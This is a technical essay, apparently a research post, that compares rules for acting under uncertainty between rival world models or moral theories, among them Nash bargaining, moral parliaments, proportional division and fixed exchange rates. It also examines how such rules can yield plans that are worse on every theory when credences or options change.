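Nash's solution is collective. Near the chosen option, a small change in $V_i$ changes the logarithm of the product in proportion to $p_i/(V_i-d_i)$. The agent therefore acts as if it were adding up credence-weighted utilities with the exchange rate

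$$k = \frac{V_1-d_1}{V_2-d_2} = \frac{10p}{800(1-p)}.$$

The last expression uses the disagreement point from the first row of the table. At a credence of 0.5 in the small model, $k$ is 0.0125, and at 0.9 it is 0.1125. Since $80k$ always equals the agent's odds, B and D have the same weighted sum, and the sum alone can't select a lottery between them. Range normalization instead gives a $k$ of about 0.0111 at every credence.

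A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a different collective rule, in which a utility function's weight is one divided by its shortfall from its own maximum. The commenter then noticed that this rule gives a function more weight the better it already does. Nash's solution has the opposite effect because it divides by the gain over a default.

### Compromise and caution

If we add a policy M to the example, worth 7 in the small model and 660 in the large one, it provides 70% of the possible gain in each. Nash's rule and range normalization over B, D and M both select M at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7, so both methods can select a good compromise.

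The two methods differ in their attitude to risk. Maximizing Nash's product is the same as maximizing

$$p\log(V_1-d_1) + (1-p)\log(V_2-d_2),$$

and the logarithm makes each extra unit of gain count for less. Like the agent who averaged square roots, an agent that uses this rule can prefer a coin toss between two policies to either policy, which violates Independence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a donor who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or animal welfare. Many people in this position would split the money. Nash's rule can justify the split even if each extra dollar does as much good as the last, but under the rule, tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss.

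Their other main objection is that the answer depends on how we divide up decisions. Suppose Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving \$1 million to homeless people and spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
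| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, Nash's rule selects the second row. If she considers them separately, it requires a coin toss for each, and she may get the third row, which is much worse under both theories. Choosing a whole policy at the start avoids this in principle, but no one could compare all possible lifetime policies.

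In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. In the paper published in 2024, they found bargaining neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

### A parliament of delegates

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes or propose compromises before they vote, and they expect each option to win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, because it believes a small minority's favourite might win. But once they have voted, the agent takes the option with the most votes, so it never acts on one that almost every delegate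 opposed.

In the four-policy example, the two groups of delegates have nothing to trade if they can only choose between B and D, so the agent follows the more probable model. If they can also choose M, both groups should vote for it, because at a credence of 0.6 in the small model, the expected lottery between B and D is worth only 6 in the small model and 420 in the large one.

Higher stakes don't give a model more delegates. Its delegates can only trade votes on decisions that matter little according to their model for votes on one that matters a lot. A model with a credence of 0.01 might therefore determine an occasional choice, but it wouldn't determine nearly all of them.

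Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage that a parliament can select compromises that maximizing expected value would reject at every exchange rate, but some of these compromises aren't worth choosing. Suppose a policy is worth 4 in the small model and 420 in the large one. A coin toss between B and D is worth 5 and 500, so delegates on both sides should prefer the coin toss.

With three equally likely theories, votes can also form a cycle. Two thirds of the delegates might prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect but think it is almost unavoidable for a method that resists extreme stakes.

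### Giving each view a share of the resources

A decision-maker can split a budget between theories without imagining a negotiation between them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone torn between two moral theories should divide their donations in proportion to their credence in each. They note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes dividing money in a similar way among "worldviews", which combine moral and factual assumptions.

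A simple split can waste the money. In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If half her money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories value her donations at

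$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

On both theories, the even split is worth 0 and giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let imaginary representatives of the theories make contracts. Each representative owns a share of the money, and the disagreement point is the result if each spends their share as they like. Nash's solution then selects the malaria nets. The credences affect only the shares, so this version needs no exponents.

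A theory with a credence of 0.001 controls \$1 in every \$1,000, however high its stakes. Someone who gives a tiny credence to a religion that promises to save souls would therefore spend only a tiny share of their money on converting people, unless the theories' representatives agreed on something better.

Proportional division, which splits resources according to the agent's credence in each view, is attractive when the views have no common unit, but it handles ordinary factual uncertainty poorly. Suppose an agent has \$100 to spend on two medicines. It thinks there is a 60% chance that only the first works and a 40% chance that only the second does, and each dollar spent on the right medicine cures one person. Splitting the money 60 to 40 cures 52 people on average, but spending it all on the first medicine cures 60. The same reasoning applies to rival world models that share a unit. Kaczmarek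 and colleagues defend proportional division only for moral uncertainty, where they doubt that a shared scale exists.

For choices that can't be divided, the proposal gives each theory a lottery ticket instead of money. If the theories can't agree, the choice is made by lottery, so someone with a credence of 0.1 in a theory that permits pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of its three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative they offer is to take whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select.

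They also reply to the problem of Jenny's two decisions. They argue that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should, even though she can't plan the rest of her life.

### Following the most probable view

If the agent has to choose B or D outright, it follows the more probable model under both the parliament and the lottery tickets without randomization. My Favourite Theory extends this to every decision. The agent follows the view with the highest credence and ignores the rest, so it never has to compare utilities between views. A view with low credence has no influence even if its stakes are enormous, and neither does a view with a credence of 0.49 if its only rival has 0.51.

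The rule also depends on how we count models. An agent might have a credence of 0.1 in a small universe and 0.09 in each of ten models of a large one. The rule then selects the small-universe model, even though the agent is 90% sure that the universe is large. Nash's rule avoids this when the ten models assign the same utilities and share a disagreement point, because their exponents add up to 0.9.

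Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as the same if the agent is certain never to face a choice where they recommend different things. This rule would keep the ten models separate if they might disagree about even one decision. Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory because it can lead to a plan that is worse according to every theory. The same objection applies to many other rules that avoid comparisons.

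### Carr's values without theories

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Carr uses expected value without assigning credence to normative theories. The agent instead divides its credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the agent can average the values, weighted by credence, without comparing units across theories.

But the agent still has to justify using the same unit. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, imagines someone who is unsure whether to eat fish and finds two value functions, each recommended by a different philosopher. Even if this person ignores the philosophers' theories and considers only the functions, they have no reason to think the functions share a unit.

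Aboodi thinks the method can work for someone who constructs the hypotheses personally. Another diner has conflicting intuitions about how much animal suffering matters. If animal suffering hardly matters, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it −1. Keeping the same unit in mind, the diner supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still worth −1, because the disappointment of missing it is equally bad, but eating it is worth −6. With equal credences, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5, compared with −1 for avoiding it, so the diner should avoid it.

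An agent that set its utilities in the small and large models separately is like the first person. An agent that values D in the large model using the unit it already uses for the small one is like the second, but it has then made the comparison itself. Carr's proposal also doesn't protect against swamping, because it still maximizes expected value.

### Voting in simulated trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting methods on simulated agents. The agents learned by trial and error on small grids where a trolley was about to hit people. Each agent divided its credence between utilitarianism, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harms the agent caused.

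In "Nash voting", each theory has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing strategy alone, not to Nash's bargaining solution. In "variance voting", theories cannot vote tactically. The method divides each theory's expected future value for each action by a standard deviation based on the average variance across the situations the agent encounters.

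In the basic problem, the agent could switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were in danger, because each theory spent its whole budget on its favourite action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, since a theory could save votes for the second problem. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one problem.

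A second problem included a compromise:

| | Push a man onto the track | Switch to a track with two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | minus the number of people in danger |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never selected the switch, though it sometimes did when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face. Variance voting selected the switch whenever the credences were fairly close.

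Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic problem. Both theories ranked it last, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the deontological theory, and the agent never chose it. But its presence increased the variance of the utilitarian values so much that the agent often stopped switching the trolley. For example, if we normalize over a single decision with ten people in danger, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.77 to switch, up from 0.5. Nash voting wasn't affected, but its training was often unstable.

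The contracts that Kaczmarek and colleagues later proposed would remove Nash voting's difficulty with compromise. At equal credences, a lottery between pushing the man and doing nothing is worth −2 to the deontological theory and, with ten people in danger, −5.5 to the utilitarian one. Both representatives would agree to switch the trolley instead.

### What could a false model gain?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and it is an even weaker one for rival world models. When two people compromise, both get something. An agent that chooses M gets 7 units if the small model is true or 660 if the large one is, but never both. If a model is false, the world it describes doesn't exist, so no one there could have benefited. Ecoffet and Lehman note a similar difference between moral uncertainty and problems with several objectives, because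 having credences suggests that only one of the functions may be true.

In Wei Dai's deal between Tom and Eve, both people could gain. A single agent that compromises between models instead accepts a worse result under one model to avoid a very bad result under another, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how the two results compare.

If the models share a unit, the agent can calculate the loss in expected utility. On the raw numbers, with a credence of 0.9 in the small model, variance normalization selected B instead of D, which lowered the agent's expected utility by 71 units. The Nash lottery that gives B with a probability of 0.9 would lower it by about 64.

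If the models have no common unit, the agent can't calculate an overall loss, but Nash's rule at least keeps its choice from depending on the arbitrary zero and unit of each model's utility scale. The rule requires a disagreement point. When two people bargain, this is the outcome if they fail to agree, and we can often find out what it would be. A conflict between world models has no such outcome, so the agent has to choose the disagreement point itself.

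## Keeping choices consistent as beliefs change

An agent makes many decisions, and what it learns between them changes its credences and sometimes its options. A rule that treats two models evenly in each decision can still lead to a series of choices with lower utility under both models than another series the agent could have chosen. This usually happens because the exchange rate between the two models' utilities changes between decisions.

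### A cycle of three choices

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method, which normalizes separately for each decision, can produce cycles. The three theories in their example could equally be world models.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
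| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, such as A and B, each theory has a single utility gap between them, and normalizing makes the three gaps equal. The agent then picks the option favoured by theories with more total credence. B ranks above A on R and T, which have a total credence of 0.7. C ranks above B on R and S, which also total 0.7, and A ranks above C on S and T, which total 0.6. An agent that starts with A would therefore pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, minus three fees, which is worse on every theory.

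When all three options are available, the theories already have the same range and variance, so their units count equally. A, B and C have expected values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the agent picks C. An agent that kept this scale for the pairwise choices would also pick C over A, because R's gap of 2 outweighs the gaps of 1 in S and T, by 0.8 to 0.6. The narrow method discards the size of R's gap when only A and C are available.

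MacAskill and colleagues doubt that arguments of this kind are decisive, because an agent with cyclic preferences may be able to regulate its own behaviour and refuse the trades. Gustafsson replies that this defence fails if the agent has even a very limited ability to reason backwards from the last trade.

An agent with only two models can't make cyclic pairwise choices, because it always follows the more probable model. But its choices can still become inconsistent when its credences change.

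### A plan that is worse on both theories

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argued that following the most credible theory leads to consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later found a case in which following this rule leads to a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every theory.

Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$. You are about to hear a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to $1/2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/4. The argument is equally likely to favour either theory. You will then choose between a compromise and a partisan option, which is slightly better than the compromise on the favoured theory and much worse on the other.

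| | $T_1$ | $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan option, if the argument favours $T_1$ | 5 | 1 |
| Partisan option, if the argument favours $T_2$ | 1 | 5 |
| Compromise, in either case | 4 | 4 |

If you follow the favoured theory, you choose the partisan option whatever you learn. To find what this plan is worth if $T_1$ is true, we need the probability that the argument will favour $T_1$ given that $T_1$ is true:

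$$P(\text{favours } T_1 \mid T_1) = \frac{P(T_1 \mid \text{favours } T_1)\,P(\text{favours } T_1)}{P(T_1)} = \frac{(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon.$$

The plan's expected value on $T_1$ is therefore

$$(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)\cdot 5 + (\tfrac12-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 = 3 + 4\varepsilon,$$

and by symmetry it is the same on $T_2$. Always taking the compromise is worth 4 on both theories, which is more whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. You can see this before you learn anything, and the calculation never compares a value on one theory with a value on the other.

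The table below has all four plans for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Plan | Value on $T_1$ | Value on $T_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always partisan | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Partisan only if the argument favours $T_1$ | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Partisan only if the argument favours $T_2$ | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Always compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two options in the first version depend on which theory the argument favours, which Gustafsson admits may seem unrealistic. He therefore gives a second version, in which the partisan option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, the compromise is worth 6 on both, and a random event unrelated to the argument determines which theory the partisan option suits. Someone who follows the favoured theory chooses the partisan option only when it suits that theory. This plan is worth $5 + 3\varepsilon$ on both theories, compared with 6 for always compromising,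 so it is worse if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3.

Another objection is that the truth of a moral theory doesn't influence which arguments philosophers come up with, so we should give each outcome a probability of 1/2 even when we suppose that $T_1$ is true. Gustafsson answers that this way of calculating would also rule out maximizing expected value on a known common scale. The objection is even weaker for world models, because each model makes its own predictions about what the agent will observe. If an observation is evidence for one model, it was more probable under that model than under its rival. The agent's options can also easily depend on which model is right.

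### Why equalizing each decision fails

Narrow range and variance normalization both lead to the always-partisan plan. With two equally weighted options, each theory's range is the gap between the options' utilities, and its standard deviation and the other four statistics are each half that gap. Dividing by any of these makes the gaps equal across theories, so the option favored by the more credible theory is chosen, as in the pairwise choices above.

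When the argument favours $T_1$, the gaps are 1 on $T_1$ and 3 on $T_2$, so normalizing makes one unit of $T_2$ count as 1/3 of a unit of $T_1$. When the argument favours $T_2$, one unit of $T_2$ counts as 3 units of $T_1$. The exchange rate differs by a factor of nine, although the agent learned nothing about the size of the units.

Nash's bargaining rule has the same problem if the agent applies it separately to each decision. With each theory's worse option as the disagreement point, the agent takes the partisan option with probability $x = 1/2 + \varepsilon$. The plan is then worth $4 - 3x + 4x^2$ on both theories, which is less than 4 whenever $x$ is below 3/4. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the plan is worth 3.64.

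Gustafsson thinks the problem affects any rule that avoids comparisons between theories. Without a comparison, we can say only that two theories disagree about each decision and that one is slightly more credible, so it's hard to see what a rule could do except follow the more credible one.

A fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, whatever its value. Let one unit of $T_2$ always count as $k$ units of $T_1$, and let $r$ be the odds on the favoured theory after the argument. If the argument favours $T_1$, the agent prefers the partisan option when $r > 3k$. If it favours $T_2$, the agent prefers the partisan option when $rk > 3$. Both can hold only if $k$ is above $3/r$ and below $r/3$, which requires $r$ to be above 3, but $r$ is below 3 because $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. An extreme value of $k$ makes the agent favour one of the theories, but the resulting plan is good according to that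 theory.

This holds generally. Let $p_i$ be the agent's initial credence in model $i$ and $k_i$ its fixed scale. If the agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule, then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_o P(o)\sum_i P(i \mid o)\,k_i\,V_i(\pi \mid o) = \sum_i p_i\,k_i\,V_i(\pi),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible observations. By choosing the best action after each observation, the agent makes the left side as large as possible, so it also makes the right side as large as possible. If some other policy were better on every model, the right side would be larger for that policy, which is a contradiction.

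Gustafsson draws the same conclusion, though he considers most exchange rates between moral theories arbitrary. Maximizing expected value at an arbitrary rate still rules out plans that are worse on every theory, as long as the rate never changes. Consistency doesn't determine which rate to use. Gustafsson objects on similar grounds to Riedener's approach of deriving the rate from axioms, because many different sets of preferences satisfy the axioms and each has its own rate.

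### Does the broad form escape?

Broad normalization sets one scale for all the decisions the agent might face. In Gustafsson's first case, each theory has a range of 1 in one situation and 3 in the other. The two situations are equally likely at the start, so both theories have an expected range of 2 and their units count equally. The agent then takes the compromise both times.

This works only if the agent keeps the weights it started with, as it would with a fundamental prior. If it uses its current beliefs instead, once it encounters the argument it gives all the weight to the decision it currently faces, so the broad method becomes a narrow one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that an agent using its current credences may choose an option knowing it will later wish it had chosen another.

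Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on probabilities it held in the past. He also objects to setting the scale by all the plans available at the start, because options that the agent can no longer reach would then affect its choice. Broad range normalization also lets such options affect the choice. Suppose that $T_2$ values the partisan option at 13 instead of 5 in the situation where the argument favours $T_2$. The expected range of $T_2$ rises to 6, so one of its units counts as 1/3 of a unit of $T_1$. If the argument then favours $T_1$, the agent switches from the compromise to the partisan option, although the 13 belongs to a situation that can no longer arise.

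The objection is serious if normalization is supposed to show how theories really compare. It matters less if the agent has no true comparison to discover, since the agent has to set a scale somehow. The agent could treat the resulting scale as constant from then on, and its later choices would depend only on that scale, its credences and the options it still has.

Gustafsson also objects to resolute choice, which means adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it even when it no longer looks best. He argues that this requires ignoring new evidence. But a policy already specifies a response to every possible observation. With a fixed exchange rate, the response that looks best in advance still looks best when the time comes, so the agent needs no special resolve to carry it out.

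### Fixed weights and changing credences

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved a theorem about a machine that acts for several people, each with their own world model and utility function. The models can have different states, but they share the machine's possible actions and observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another.

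According to the theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities. The weights start at some fixed values $w_i$, and after a series of observations $o$ and actions $a$, person $i$'s weight is proportional to

$$w_i\,P_i(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)),$$

where the last factor is the probability that the person's model gave to those observations, given those actions. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal if all the initial weights are positive.

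In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. A robot that always gives them equal weight splits the cake, and each gets 20. If the robot instead multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the cake's actual color, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's when the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake scores $9 \times 30 = 270$, while splitting it scores $9 \times 20 + 20 = 200$. When the cake is green, Bob gets all of it. Each of them therefore expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, and Critch and Russell show that no fixed weights could achieve this for both.

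For a single agent with several world models, $w_i$ is its initial credence in model $i$ multiplied by that model's scale. Bayes' rule already multiplies the credence by the right factor, so the agent has to update its credences and keep the scales fixed. The robot that always splits the cake changes its weights too little. Gustafsson's agent changes them too much if it normalizes each decision. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the evidence should change the relative weight of the two theories by a factor of 1.5, but renormalizing multiplies the favoured theory's relative weight by a further factor of 3.

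### Normalizing today or in two days

A method that measures what the agent can still achieve gives different results at different times. Armstrong gave an example in the comments on *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a post about combining a person's conflicting preferences. One utility function, $u$, will be settled at 0 or 1 within a day, after which nothing can change it by more than $10^{-10}$. Another, $v$, is 1 if the person takes the same action every day for ten years and 0 otherwise.

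On the first day, both functions have a range of about 1, so range normalization gives their units equal weight. Two days later, the range of $v$ is still 1 if the person has kept up the routine, but the range of $u$ is tiny. If the person normalizes again, each unit of $u$ counts billions of times as much as before. Suppose the person's credence in $u$ is 0.6 and they can get the last $10^{-10}$ of $u$ only by breaking the routine. On the first day's scale, breaking it would be absurd, because it would gain $0.6 \times 10^{-10}$ and lose 0.4. On the new scale, it gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the person gives up the ten-year project.

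Changes in the agent's abilities have a similar effect. A commenter on the post compared a person who controls one eight-billionth of the universe with one who controls all of it. For a utility function that is linear in resources, the second person's range is 8 billion times larger. For a function with steeply diminishing returns, it might be only 2 or 100 times larger. An agent that gained this much power and then renormalized would reduce the linear function's relative weight by a factor of 80 million to 4 billion. The commenter thought it strange that two people who differ only in their abilities should end up with different values.

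Armstrong proposed normalizing once, at a particular time, and never repeating it. The commenter replied that we would almost certainly regret this, which suggests that something is wrong with the idea. Armstrong thought such regret was inevitable for any method based on differences in future expected value. One could normalize from an idealized point in the past, but that also requires choosing a time.

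An agent that normalizes once may still feel fairly mild regret, later wishing it had given one function more weight. But its policy isn't worse on every function, as it can be when an agent keeps renormalizing.

### When the agent discovers a new world model

An agent can't normalize over policies it has never thought of. A new world model may reveal new policies, and these can change the spread of utilities in the old models as well.

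Suppose the agent in the four-policy example has a credence of 0.6 in the small model and 0.4 in the large one. It has normalized by range, so one large-model unit counts as 1/90 of a small-model unit, and it has chosen B. It then discovers a third model and gives it a credence of 0.2. B and D have equal value in the third model, but considering this model makes the agent aware of a new policy, N, which is worth −20 in the small model and 0 in the large one.

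The agent first has to adjust its old credences. Under reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps the relative probabilities of old possibilities the same, these credences fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2. *Unforeseen Evidence* extends the rule with ordinary conditioning for discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities. We assume here that the discovery gives no information about the two old models.

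If the agent keeps its old scale, B's advantage is $0.48 \times 10 = 4.8$ and D's is $0.32 \times 800/90 \approx 2.8$, so it still chooses B. But N has increased the small model's range to 30, so if the agent normalizes again, each large-model unit counts as 1/30 instead of 1/90. D's advantage then rises to about 8.5, and the agent switches to D, even though it has learned nothing about B or D and would never choose policy N.

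If the agent has already spent resources preparing for B, it must now spend more to switch to D. It would have been better off in all three models if it had chosen D at the start. Any discovery can make earlier preparations look wasteful, but this one gave the agent no reason to change its mind. An agent that expects many such discoveries can also foresee that it will keep switching.

A different normalization wouldn't reliably prevent this. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization can both ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences unless one utility function determines every choice. A constant exchange rate can do both, but the agent then has to set the rate without calculating it from the options.

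Keeping the old scale has drawbacks too. It gives lasting influence to whatever policies the agent happened to know about first, so two agents that now have the same models, credences and options may choose differently. It also doesn't determine how to scale the third model. On the old scale, the small model's range has grown to 30 and the large model's is still 10, so the agent can't give the third model the same range as both. Matching it to the small model gives it three times the weight that matching it to the large one would.

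If the agent got its exchange rate from a translation or a shared experience, it has no reason to change the rate when it thinks of a new policy, because the value of a warm room, for example, doesn't depend on what else the agent could do. If the rate came only from equalizing a statistic, keeping it is still the safer default, because each revision can make the agent reverse choices it has already spent resources on.

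A new model could also contain real information about the exchange rate, for example by explaining what the quantities in both old models have in common. The agent can prepare for this by spreading its credence over differently scaled versions of each model, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral theories. Evidence then changes the agent's credence in each version, so the agent never has to rescale them. This approach requires a fixed unit, which a purely conventional normalization lacks.

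An agent that knows its list of models is incomplete could reserve some credence for models it hasn't discovered. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes treating what is not yet understood as a single event and dividing it up with each discovery. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø have extended reverse Bayesianism to people who know they are unaware of some things. These approaches help with the credences, but the agent would still have to decide how much was at stake in a model it couldn't yet describe.

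### When credences differ between options

An agent can also choose something that is worse on every theory within a single decision. Szabo and Modgil proved a general result about this, which covers their example of the robot that rejects the room both theories prefer. The result concerns the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking must do so too. They show that a rule violates this principle under three assumptions:

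- The agent can have a different set of credences in the theories for each option.
- Context can turn any initial credences into any such collection of credences.
- If any theory scores option X higher than any theory, possibly a different one, scores option Y, then some collection of credences makes the rule rank X above Y.

To see why, suppose every theory ranks Y above X, but the highest score for X is above the lowest score for Y. In the robot's case, the right room's score of 3 on the second theory is higher than the left room's score of 1 on the first. If context leads the robot to put nearly all its credence in the second theory when it evaluates the right room, and in the first when it evaluates the left, the right room gets the higher expected score even though both theories rank the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness meets the third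 assumption and that both of their methods for adjusting credences meet the second.

The first assumption does most of the work. If the agent uses the same credences $p_i$ for both options, Y's advantage in expected value is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(V_i(Y)-V_i(X)\bigr),$$

which is positive whenever every theory prefers Y. Context can then change the credences as freely as it likes without violating the principle. The third assumption also compares one theory's score with another's, so the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit. For world models with arbitrary zeros, adding a constant to one model's utilities could change whether the condition holds.

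An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about which model is true could end up with separate credences for each option, even without any adjustment for context. It might then prefer a policy that is worse in every model because choosing it would be a sign that the agent lives in a better world. Critch and Russell's rule excludes this by using $\mathrm{do}(a)$ to treat the machine's actions as interventions from outside the model, so only its observations can change the weights.
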